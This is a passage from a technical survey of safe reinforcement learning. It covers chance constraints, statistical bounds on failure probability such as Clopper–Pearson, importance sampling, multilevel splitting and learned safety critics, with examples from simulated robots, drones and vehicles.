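Their second estimator replaces G at each step with the product of two factors, whether the run has been safe so far and an estimate of the probability that it will stay safe from the next step on. A run that fails late therefore still contributes to the gradient at the steps before the failure. However, the algorithm also has to learn the estimate, and an error in it biases the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that the new weights vary less than G, but their proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms, so the evidence for the full estimator is experimental. On a simulated lunar lander with a speed limit at every step and a safety target of 95 percent, policies trained with the plain estimator were safe in 93.3 percent of runs on average, and those trained with the second estimator in 95.3 percent. Policies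 trained with a cumulative constraint were safe in 89.0 percent of runs, and those trained with no constraint in 84.3 percent.

Results are worse on longer tasks. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) trained policies on six simulated tasks with a horizon of 200 steps, again with a 95 percent target. In one task, a ball had to run along a track within speed and position limits. Whole-run training ended with a return of 3 and a safety probability of 0.61, so the policy had almost stopped doing the task and still missed the safety target. Training on single steps gave a return of 374 with nearly the same safety probability, 0.60.

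Chen and Paternain propose a compromise, a bonus for each step at which the current state and the five before it were all safe. On the ball task, this raised safety to 0.87 with a return of 380. The window does not make the union bound less strict, since one unsafe step in the middle of an episode removes the bonus from six steps. The improvement probably comes from a better training signal. Safety with the window was between 0.80 and 0.88 on the six tasks, below the target on all of them. The whole-run version exceeded 0.95 safety on two of the tasks, but with less than half the window version's return.

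Another way to avoid the sparse indicator is to use the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost C, to which every run contributes. Tangri and Calliess apply Cantelli's inequality, which for any budget ℓ above the mean gives

Pr( C ≥ ℓ ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

The bound changes smoothly with the policy and holds for any distribution with that mean and variance, but it can be very loose. With a budget of 10 unsafe steps, policy A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so the bound on its probability of exceeding the budget is 0.55, while the true probability is 0.01. In the paper's experiments on three benchmark tasks, its method was the only one that reliably kept to the constraint during training. However, the paper claims stability for dense costs, and a cost that is zero in nearly every run is sparse.

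*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest cost in a run rather than the total, so 100 unsafe steps are no worse than one. It limits the mean of that highest cost plus k times its variance. This keeps the highest cost within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. If some policy behaves almost identically in every run, ψ is close to zero and the guarantee is weak unless k is very large.

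A chance constraint is also flawed because it does not limit how a policy uses its permitted failures. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that violate the state constraints because failed runs have a low cost. In one test environment, where the aim was to keep running costs low, the average cost was 0.96 for failed runs and 16.38 for safe runs. A revised formulation optimizes performance only over the runs that stay safe. Under this formulation, the average cost of failed runs rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs hardly changed, at 16.23.

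The best action may also depend on whether a violation has already happened, because further caution cannot make a failed run safe again. The best policy may therefore require memory, unless the state is extended to record whether a violation has occurred.

### A humanoid, a drone and a return to average cost

Mestres and colleagues set out to train real robots under chance constraints. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning), changes how each update of the policy works. Let V₀ be the quantity to minimize, such as the negative of the return, and let V₁ measure the constraint, with V₁ ≤ 0 when the policy satisfies it. For a chance constraint, V₁ is the failure probability minus δ. An ordinary update moves the parameters in the direction −∇V₀. RSGF-RL picks the direction ξ closest to it that satisfies

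α V₁ + ∇V₁ · ξ + (β/2) ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. A policy with room to spare may use up part of its margin in one update, and a policy in violation has to reduce the violation. The last term restricts large steps, for which the gradient is a poor guide. In practice the algorithm first computes a normal PPO update and keeps it if it meets the condition. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest direction that does. If no direction qualifies, it moves so as to reduce V₁ and ignores the reward.

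The accompanying theorem covers every policy that appears during K updates. With probability at least 1 − Kδ′, where δ′ is the accepted chance of misleading data in one update,

V₁ after t updates ≤ Πₜ · (V₁ at the start) + (1 − Πₜ) · c̄.

Πₜ is a product of factors 1 − αh, one for each update, where h is the step size. This product shrinks toward zero, so the influence of an unsafe starting policy fades. The margin c̄ combines the estimates' bias and sampling error, and only the sampling error disappears with more rollouts. If c̄ were 0.02 and the first policy were safe, then, at the stated confidence, every policy in training would have a failure probability of at most δ + 0.02. Mestres and colleagues also prove that the updates come close to a point where no small permitted change improves the return, up to the bias and sampling error.

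They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation on three tasks, with 10-second episodes of 500 steps and δ = 0.1. For walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, stay within limits on roll and pitch, and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. For squatting, the base had to stay above 0.4 metres, and for crawling, the base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres. A fourth task used a small Crazyflie drone, which flew to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved toward it. Its episodes had 1,000 steps, δ was 0.05, and the unsafe set included a margin of 0.1 metres around each obstacle.

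Mestres and colleagues found that the chance constraint's whole-run indicator tended to stall learning on these tasks, possibly because it is so sparse, so they went back to a cumulative cost based on the union bound. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(N+1), and a safe one has a small negative cost. They also smoothed the cost inside the safe set, so that it rises from −δ/(N+1) toward zero as the state approaches the boundary. This gives the policy a warning before any violation occurs, which the indicator cannot do.

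With this cost, RSGF-RL had far fewer episodes with a violation than plain PPO on the walking task, at a similar final reward. It also kept to the height limits in squatting and crawling, while plain PPO did not. On squatting, which had more baselines, RSGF-RL was safer and got a higher reward than CPO (constrained policy optimization), an established method that limits the estimated cost at each update. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but RSGF-RL does not require finding that penalty, which varied greatly between tasks. On the drone, PPO violated the constraint more often than RSGF-RL even with safety penalties, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The trained policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that approached it. Those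 runs were demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

The theorem does not certify these policies because, as Mestres and colleagues state, their experiments do not meet its conditions on the step size and the number of rollouts. The required number of rollouts grows slightly faster than the number of policy parameters. The squatting network has more than 160,000 parameters, while each update used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps, about half a second of a ten-second episode. The estimates are also biased because they rely on learned critics and repeated PPO steps, and no tight bound on that bias is available. The theorem also assumes a fixed constraint, but the height limit for crawling tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

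Even if all the conditions held, the bound would guarantee little for the humanoid. With the published settings, αh is 0.00001, so about 94 percent of any initial violation could remain after the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run. As Mestres and colleagues point out, the trained policies were much safer than the bound implies, but the evidence for this is the share of simulated episodes with a violation.

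## Estimating the probability by running the controller

The simplest estimate of a failure probability is the share of runs with a violation, which Mestres and colleagues used for their humanoid. This approach is called Monte Carlo estimation. The evaluator freezes the policy, draws a random start state, runs the closed-loop system to the horizon with fresh noise, and records 1 if the state entered the unsafe set at any step and 0 otherwise. If k of n runs fail, the estimate is k/n. The evaluator does not need to know the transition rule T or how the policy works internally. The accuracy also does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method works for a humanoid as well as for a pendulum.

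Suppose that 200 ten-step runs of the four-state system, all starting from state 0, include 6 failures. The estimated failure probability is 0.03, which is close to the exact value of 0.0323 partly by luck. About 96 percent of such batches contain between 2 and 11 failures, so the estimate could easily have been as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.055. An evaluator who has only the runs needs a bound that accounts for this variation.

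### An exact bound from the number of failures

If every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer in n runs is

Pr( K ≤ k ) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. The sum falls as p rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of p at which the sum equals α, with α = 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. For any larger p, so few failures would be an event rarer than 1 in 20.

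The bound is false only when the true p lies above it. This happens only if the evaluator observes so few failures that, under the true p, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below α. All the counts that low have a combined probability below α, so the probability of getting a false bound is below α, whatever p is.

For 6 failures in 200 runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 0.058. A two-sided interval, with half of α in each tail, runs from 0.011 to 0.064 and contains the true value, 0.0323. The system is in fact safe in more than 95 percent of runs, but 200 runs are too few to establish this, and the data support only a lower bound of 94.2 percent. Software usually computes the upper bound on the failure probability as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does this for vendor-supplied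 policies whose internals the evaluator cannot access.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, k/n plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard error. For the same 6 failures, its one-sided 95 percent upper limit is 0.0498. An evaluator using it would conclude that the policy is at least 95 percent safe, which the exact bound does not support. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 0 regardless of the number of runs.

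More runs do not reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the nominal 95 percent interval contains a true failure probability of 0.005. The rate is 94.5 percent with 591 runs but only 79.2 percent with 592. It drops because an evaluator who sees exactly one failure gets an upper limit of 0.005006 with 591 runs and 0.004997 with 592, which is just too low to include the true value. For any fixed number of runs, the share of intervals that contain the true value falls to zero as the failure probability approaches zero, and a good controller's failure probability should be close to zero.

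Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" for general use and prefer intervals whose error rate is close to the stated one on average. They make an exception for users who require the confidence level to hold for every p, and a safety claim is a good reason to require it. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* accordingly treats Clopper–Pearson as the safe default for yes-or-no outcomes. The interval is only slightly conservative in the four-state example, where 200 runs produce a false 95 percent bound only if two or fewer fail. That happens 4.2 percent of the time, below the permitted 5 percent.

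### When no run fails

With k = 0 only one term of the sum remains, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to α gives

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95 percent confidence this is roughly 3/n. Solving for n gives the number of runs, all free of failure, that an evaluator needs in order to claim a given limit:

| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
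| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than lowering the limit. For the 1 percent limit, going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence raises the number of runs from 299 to 688, while a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs at the same confidence.

The same formula applies to any event that has not yet happened. *REIN* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models, uses it for questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. The chance of a right answer could still be as high as 31 percent after 8 wrong answers, and as high as 4.6 percent after 64.

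A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average is well inside the 1 percent limit, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. An evaluator who planned to tolerate one failure would need 473 runs for the same limit, and 628 to tolerate two. The evaluator has to choose the number of tolerated failures before testing, because extending the test after a failure raises the error rate. Suppose an evaluator runs 299 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the series to 473, accepting the policy if there are no more failures. Under this procedure, a policy that fails slightly more than 1 percent of the time would have a 7.6 percent chance of passing at one stage or the other, although each stage on its own has an error rate below 5 percent.

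### What can invalidate the count

The bound assumes independent runs. GS and colleagues ensure this by drawing a new start state and new noise for every episode and resetting the simulator each time. The assumption fails if an evaluator uses 20 recorded wind profiles ten times each and the wind determines whether the rod falls. The 200 runs then amount to only 20 independent trials. With no failures, the correct bound is 13.9 percent, but the formula with n = 200 gives 1.5 percent.

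The policy also has to be fixed before the test. Training produces many versions of a policy, and testing them all and keeping the one with the best record makes a lucky pass more likely. If 50 versions each fail in slightly more than 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure is about 92 percent. To correct for this, the evaluator can test the chosen version again on fresh runs, or divide α by 50 from the start, which raises the requirement to 688 failure-free runs per version. Any further training, even to repair a failure that the test revealed, produces a new, untested policy.

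The initial states used in testing should come from the same distribution as those in use, because the failure probability depends on the initial state. An evaluator who knows both distributions can correct for a difference by weighting the runs, as in importance sampling, described below, but weighting cannot account for initial states that the test never included.

The hardest assumption to check is that the simulator matches the real machine. Suppose the simulator moves the rod from state 2 to state 3 with probability 0.2, but a worn bearing makes the probability 0.3 on the real machine. The real failure probability over ten steps is then 0.0476. A million simulated runs would give a very narrow interval around 0.0323, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the simulated data. GS and colleagues repeat the whole test at several levels of added noise in the observations and actions.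 This shows how quickly safety deteriorates as conditions worsen, but only for the kinds of disturbance the evaluator added.

### The cost of rare failures

An estimate of a small probability is useful only if its error is small relative to that probability. When p is small, the standard error of k/n is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, so the accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, np. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 expected failures. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that means a million runs. *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input–output models* (Morio, Balesdent and colleagues, 2014) gives the same figure, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The four-state system needs only about 3,000 runs.

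In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a trained policy controlling a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would need more than 300,000 test episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. Plain testing also could not rank 36 of the 50 versions saved during training, because none of those 36 failed in the test.

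An evaluator who only needs to find a failure can search for one. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system by searching for errors in the perceived positions of other vehicles that would cause a failure. Two search methods found rare failures where plain Monte Carlo testing found none. A search can give engineers a fault to repair, but the number of failures it finds is weak evidence of their probability because it deliberately looks for them.

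### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator replaces the true probabilities of random events with other ones, called the proposal, under which more runs fail. Each failing run τ then counts with a weight instead of counting as 1:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(τ) over the failing runs, where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ).

Here p(τ) is the probability of the run under the true rule and q(τ) is its probability under the proposal. A run occurs with probability q(τ) and adds p(τ)/q(τ), so its average contribution is p(τ), as it should be. This works as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failing run that is possible under the true rule.

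In the four-state example, suppose the proposal moves the rod from state 0 to 1 with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1, and from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. About 40 percent of ten-step runs now fail. The run 0, 1, 2, 3 has a true probability of 0.004 and a proposal probability of 0.0625, so its weight is 0.064. If the run first stays at 0 for one step, its weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.75 and becomes 0.077. With this proposal, 220 runs give a relative error of 10 percent, about a fourteenth of the number plain sampling needs.

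Producing more failures does not always improve the estimate. If the proposal makes each of the three moves toward the line with probability 0.9, more than 99 percent of runs fail, but reaching a 10 percent relative error takes over five million runs. Runs in which the rod stays upright for several steps before it falls make up much of the true failure probability, but the proposal almost never produces them, and each one has a huge weight. A typical batch of 1,000 runs contains few of them, so its estimate is well below the true failure probability.

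On a real simulator, the evaluator usually changes the distribution of the disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, do this at every step. The policy and the physics are the same under both rules, so their probabilities cancel and the weight becomes

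w(τ) = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ),

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t, d its true distribution and q the proposal. A product of 200 such ratios can easily be enormous or close to zero, and the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities in a run. The proposal therefore has to be good, and Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to supply it. The algorithm simulates a batch of runs, favours those that failed or came close, adjusts the network to make similar disturbances more likely, and repeats. One of their tests was an inverted pendulum with random torques. In 200 plain runs it never fell, while the trained proposal pushed the rod in whichever direction it was already leaning and produced falls on both sides.

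Another option, used by Uesato and colleagues, is to change only how start states are chosen. They picked each start state in proportion to its usual probability times the square root of its estimated chance of failure. If the three safe states of the example were equally likely starts, 19 percent of the runs would start at state 0, 28 percent at state 1 and 53 percent at state 2. A learned predictor, trained on earlier versions of the policy that fell more often, estimated the chances of failure. To get within a factor of three of the true probability 95 percent of the time, the method needed 15,000 runs for the humanoid, while plain sampling needed 510,000. For a simulated racing car, it needed 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for plain sampling. The predictor is of little use if the finished policy fails in ways that the earlier versions did not.

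Extreme weights have a simple remedy, the defensive mixture. For each run, the evaluator uses the proposal q with probability α and the true rule p otherwise (α is now a mixing share, unrelated to the confidence level). The weight becomes

w = p / ( α q + (1 − α) p ) ≤ 1 / (1 − α),

because the second term of the denominator alone is (1 − α)p. With α = 0.5, no run can count for more than 2, however bad q is. The over-aggressive proposal in the four-state example would then need about 6,100 runs at most, instead of more than five million. The choice between the two rules has to be made once per run. Mixing separately at each of 200 steps with α = 0.15 would leave a limit of 1/0.85 per step, and more than 100 trillion for the whole run.

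### Failures that the proposal misses

A proposal built around one kind of failure can give an estimate that is stable but wrong. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang et al., 2020) proves this for a system with a single random input that fails when the input is very high or very low. For example, if the input is standard normal and the system fails above +3 and below −3, the true failure probability is 0.0027. An evaluator who knows only about the high side draws from a normal distribution centred on 3. Half of the runs fail, the weights look reasonable, and the estimate settles at 0.00135. A failure on the low side appears about once in a billion draws, with a weight above 700,000. Until one appears, the sample variance does not reveal that the estimate omits half of the failure probability.

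For a pendulum, this would mean testing only falls to the left. A defensive mixture helps if the missed failures are common enough to appear among the runs that follow the true rule. With 10,000 runs and α = 0.5, about seven failures on the low side would appear. If those failures had a probability of one in a million, the same runs would almost certainly miss them. A very wide proposal covers both sides but can waste samples. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives an example in which many samples land in the harmless region between two kinds of failure.

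Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposals missed nothing important, because their estimates agreed with the true failure probabilities. They could check this agreement only because they had also measured those probabilities by plain sampling, with 20 million runs for the humanoid. When that much sampling is impractical, they suggest running both methods side by side and using the plain estimate if plain sampling turns up several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

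### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches rare failures in stages and leaves the true probabilities alone. To cross the line in the four-state example, the rod must first lean and then come near the line, so

Pr(reach 3) = Pr(reach 1) · Pr(reach 2, given 1) · Pr(reach 3, given 2) = 0.651 × 0.239 × 0.207 = 0.0323.

The probability of each stage is much larger than the product of all of them, so it takes fewer runs to estimate. For example, six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of one in a million. The evaluator simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failure, makes copies of them that continue with fresh noise, and repeats this until some copies fail. According to Morio and colleagues, physicists proposed the idea in 1951, and it is most accurate when all the stages are equally likely. They recommend it mainly for probabilities below one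 in a million, since importance sampling is more efficient for less rare events.

The method needs a graded measure of how close a run came to failing, such as the smallest distance to the forbidden line. It also shares the weakness Arief and colleagues found in importance sampling. If every surviving copy descends from runs that leaned left, falls to the right drop out of the estimate without warning. Companies that test self-driving systems already use such techniques, according to practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026). The practitioners named traffic scenarios with many variables as a key limitation, although Morio and colleagues had listed high-dimensional problems among the method's strengths.

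### Certifying a set of starting states

An importance-sampling estimate also needs a confidence bound, but Clopper–Pearson does not apply because the weighted outcomes are no longer just 0 or 1. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that applies to weighted outcomes. A viable initial set is a collection of start states from which the system meets its specification. Engineers often compute such a set from a simplified model and then need to know how likely a start state inside it is to fail in a more realistic model.

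The method begins by exploring. A statistical model called a Gaussian process learns from simulated runs which starts fail, and it mostly picks new starts near the boundary where it is least certain. The algorithm then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures and spreads a proposal evenly over that shape. It mixes this proposal with the normal distribution of starts, as above, and draws N fresh samples. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

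Z̄ + √( 2 V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ),

where Z̄ is the importance-sampling estimate, V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W = 1/(1 − α) the largest possible weight. The last term explains the need for a defensive mixture, since without a limit on the weights there would be no bound. It also makes the bound loose in small samples. With 200 runs of the good proposal for the four-state system, where no failing run has a weight above 0.23, a typical 95 percent bound would be about 0.051. The exact bound from 6 failures in 200 plain runs was 0.058, so little of the fourteenfold advantage in variance remains.

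Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two systems. In the first, a car has to brake behind another and avoid hitting it for 10 seconds. They computed the viable set for brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², then simulated brakes that slow it at only 3 m/s². The true failure probability, estimated from 100 million plain samples, was 0.00845, and the failures lay in a thin strip along the edge of the set. The gap between the new bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs. For the exact binomial bound, the gap shrank in proportion to 1/√N, so ten times as many runs reduced it only by a factor of about three.

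The second system was a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables. It had to be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay below 1.5 metres until the fifth. With a million samples, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143. The true value was about 0.0137. The new bound is slightly tighter than one would expect from the formula. With these settings, the formula leaves a margin of about 0.0002 even for a perfect proposal, and this one missed some of the failures. Rounding or a slightly low estimate in that sample could explain the difference. A margin of 0.0002 would still be an improvement, since plain sampling would need about seven million runs to match it.

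Both systems fail in around 1 percent of runs, often enough for plain sampling to estimate the probability. Neither test shows how the bound performs when only one run in a million fails. The exploration stage would then have far more trouble finding any failures from which to build a proposal.

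## Learned predictors of constraint violation

Counting failures gives an average over the start states in the test, and counting them separately for every state would take far too many runs. A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that instead estimates the chance of a future violation from a given state, or from a given state and action. For the four-state example, it would be a table of three numbers. For a pendulum, it accepts any angle and velocity, including combinations that never occurred in training.

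### The training target

One way to train a critic is to run the policy many times, label each state by whether the run violated the constraint within the next H steps, and fit a classifier to the labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this but gives distant violations less weight, because their labels are less reliable. This weighting lowers the predicted risk. If violations count half as much as safe outcomes, training pushes the prediction for a state with a 10 percent chance of violation toward about 5 percent.

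A more common method learns from one transition at a time, without waiting for the run to end. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, take a recorded state s and action a, the next state s′, and the policy's next action a′. If s is unsafe, the target for the critic's output is 1. If s is safe, the target is the critic's own estimate for s′ and a′, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

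target = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · Q(s′, a′),

where I(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target, and moves on to another transition. It computes the targets with a slightly outdated copy of the network, so that they don't shift with every adjustment.

Suppose all outputs in the four-state example start at zero. The output for state 3 becomes 1 first. Recorded moves from 2 to 3 then raise the output for state 2, moves from 1 to 2 raise the output for state 1, and so on back to state 0. The exact recursion spreads the same information but requires the transition probabilities.

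### What the discount does to the output

After enough training on good data, the output approaches the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps until the first violation and runs without a violation count as zero. With γ = 0.99, a violation counts as 0.90 if it is 10 steps ahead, 0.37 if it is 100, and about 0.05 if it is 300.

In the four-state example, a perfectly trained critic with this discount would give 0.288 for state 0, 0.317 for state 1 and 0.449 for state 2. The 0.288 is the failure probability of a run that has a 1 percent chance of ending before each step, and so lasts about 100 steps on average. The true failure probability from state 0 is 0.032 over 10 steps, about 0.57 over 200 steps, and 1 over an infinite horizon. An evaluator cannot compute the 200-step probability from 0.288 without knowing when the violations happen.

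Discounting can also rank states incorrectly. A state from which the system is certain to fail in exactly 300 steps gets a critic output of 0.05. A state with a 10 percent chance of failure at the next step, and no risk after that, gets 0.10. The second state therefore appears twice as dangerous, although its probability of failure is a tenth of the first state's.

Training methods use a discount because it makes the repeated updates converge. Dropping it would not help much by itself, as Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) explain in *EigenSafe*. Over an infinite horizon the safety probability is typically zero at every state, so it no longer distinguishes one state from another. They propose to learn how the safety probability decays instead. Over a long horizon of t steps it approaches

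p(s) ≈ c · φ(s) · λᵗ,

where λ is the same for every state, φ(s) measures the relative safety of state s, and c is a constant. For the four-state example λ is 0.9958, so about 0.42 percent of the surviving runs fail at each step. With φ set to 1 for state 0, it is 0.958 for state 1 and 0.770 for state 2. State 2 is thus 77 percent as safe as state 0 over any long horizon, and the ratio already holds at 10 steps, where the exact values are 0.7447 and 0.9677.

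The formula requires that the system can reach any safe state from any other before it fails. Jang and colleagues learn λ and φ from recorded transitions without a discount. An evaluator can use the result to rank states and make statements about ratios, but calculating an actual probability also requires c, which the method does not learn, and a horizon long enough for the approximation to hold.

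### Errors that spread, and errors that nobody notices

Training the critic on targets computed from its own estimates is called bootstrapping, and it spreads errors from one state to another. Suppose there is little data near the forbidden line, and the critic's estimate for state 2, the least visited state, is 0.20 instead of 0.449. Even with perfect data for the other two states, the predicted risk in state 0, the most visited state, then settles at 0.13 instead of 0.29.

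Data near the unsafe set are scarce because a careful program avoids going there. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) measured the effect by comparing predicted safety levels for 1,000 randomly chosen controls with the results of 100 simulated runs of each. When the program could explore without limits, the mean squared error was 0.0023, which is about the sampling noise of a 100-run estimate. Under the strictest safety limits on exploration, it was 0.70. A constant guess of 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25, so the predictions were useless over much of the range. The mean squared error does not show whether they were too optimistic or too cautious.

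A network's output doesn't show when the network lacks relevant training data, and this does more harm when a program searches for the highest-scoring action. Jang and colleagues found this with a robot arm that had to pour a bowl of almonds into a pan without spilling. At each step, they sampled 50 actions from a trained policy and scored them for safety. Choosing higher-scoring actions generally made the robot safer, but always choosing the top one did not. They attribute this to actions unlike any in the training data, which can get high scores by mistake. Choosing the tenth-best action worked best in their 20 trials per setting.

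Several methods train more than one critic and use the more pessimistic outputs. This reduces the effect of random training errors, but the critics usually learn from the same data. If those data contain no falls to the left, the critics can all rate leaning left as safe.

### Using a critic to steer exploration

Srinivasan and colleagues built their critic to reduce failures during training. The policy first trains on an easier version of the task, where failures do no harm, and the critic learns from the policy's failures. The policy then trains on the real task, and the algorithm rejects any action whose predicted failure probability exceeds a limit ε. If every sampled action exceeds the limit, the algorithm takes the one with the lowest predicted probability.

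Early policies often follow a safe action with an unsafe one, so a critic trained on all the recorded data would overestimate the risk of safe actions. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it was already screening actions. In the second phase, the critic stays fixed while the policy keeps changing, so the critic's estimates describe the behavior of an older policy.

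One test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, that first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. With the method, the robot fell in about 5 percent of episodes during the second phase. With plain SAC, it fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1 percent. The program took the longer route with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2.

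The limit thus controls how much risk the policy takes, but this does not make ε a bound on the failure rate. A proof shows that the discounted failure probability stays below ε throughout the second phase, but it assumes, among other things, that the critic is exact for every state and action it has learned from, and that the first phase covered every state and action that comes up in the second. Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. There, the critic ranked actions usefully, and the 5 percent figure comes from counting falls.

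### Estimating whether a violation ever occurs

Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), define a reachability estimation function φ(s), the probability that a run from state s ever enters the unsafe set. (It is unrelated to the φ above.) It satisfies

φ(s) = max{ I(s), average of φ(s′) },

which is the exact recursion without a count of the steps left. For training, however, they replace the second term with γ · φ(s′) so that the estimates converge. Since I(s) is either 0 or 1 and φ is at most 1, this target is the same number as in *Learning to be Safe*. The definition covers violations at any time, but the trained function discounts late ones just as a safety critic does.

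Training uses the estimate in a new way, as the weight between two aims. The policy is trained to increase reward under a constraint on cost where a violation is unlikely, and to reduce the cost and return to states from which it can remain safe where a violation is likely.

For this purpose, φ should describe the safest possible policy, not the current one. Ganai and colleagues update the estimate more slowly than the policy, and prove convergence to a locally optimal policy under conditions on the learning rates. Changing the estimate's learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction produced overcautious policies with low rewards. An evaluator has to be careful with such a function, because a low value may mean only that some policy, not necessarily the current one, could stay safe from that state.

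In one test, a simulated robot had to press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. An earlier reachability method, designed for systems without randomness, earned slightly more reward than the new method but had over three times as many violations. On a running task, the new method had no violations and the highest reward among the constrained methods. These figures are evidence that the estimate is useful in training, but they don't measure its accuracy.

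The cone-constrained method of Hao and colleagues, whose braking test appeared earlier, uses a similar function with a graded measure of danger. Let u(s) be 0 in a safe state and rise toward 1 as the violation gets worse. Their constraint aggregation function F then satisfies

F(s) = u(s) + γ · (1 − u(s)) · average of F(s′).

If u could only be 0 or 1, F would again be the average of γᵀ. Grading violations by severity gives the policy a better training signal but makes the output harder to interpret. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.09 both for a single mild violation (u = 0.1) after 10 steps and for a severe violation that is certain to occur after 240 steps.

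F is zero if and only if the state is feasible for the policy, so its zero level marks the boundary an evaluator wants to know. The network learns a smoothed version of F that is slightly above zero even in feasible states, so Hao and colleagues use a small threshold instead of zero. In the braking task, the learned boundary closely followed the true stopping curve over most of the range, with larger errors where the program had explored little.

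The "cone" is a set of permitted directions for updating the policy. Let g be the direction that raises the return fastest and h the one that lowers F fastest. If they conflict, the algorithm removes from g the part that opposes h,

g⁺ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h,

does the same for h, and moves in a weighted sum of the two results. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step then improves both the return and the average of F. The proof assumes exact gradients, while the real algorithm estimates them from rollouts and a learned F.

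In the braking task, the trained policy and CPO both stopped the car from all 15 test states, but the trained policy's cost was 1.05 percent above the optimum and CPO's was 39 percent above. In a harder task, in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, the policy's violation rate near the end of training was 0.48 percent, compared with 48 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. The policy's rate was 4.9 percent in the corresponding task with a simple point robot. The theorem guarantees the direction of improvement but not its size, so it would also hold for a policy whose violation rate fell from 60 percent to 59.

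### Calculating the risk before the first run

With a learned model of the system's motion, one can estimate the safety probability of a new policy without running it. In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) train a Gaussian process to predict how the state changes after each action. Each prediction has a mean and a variance, and the variance is larger where data are scarce.

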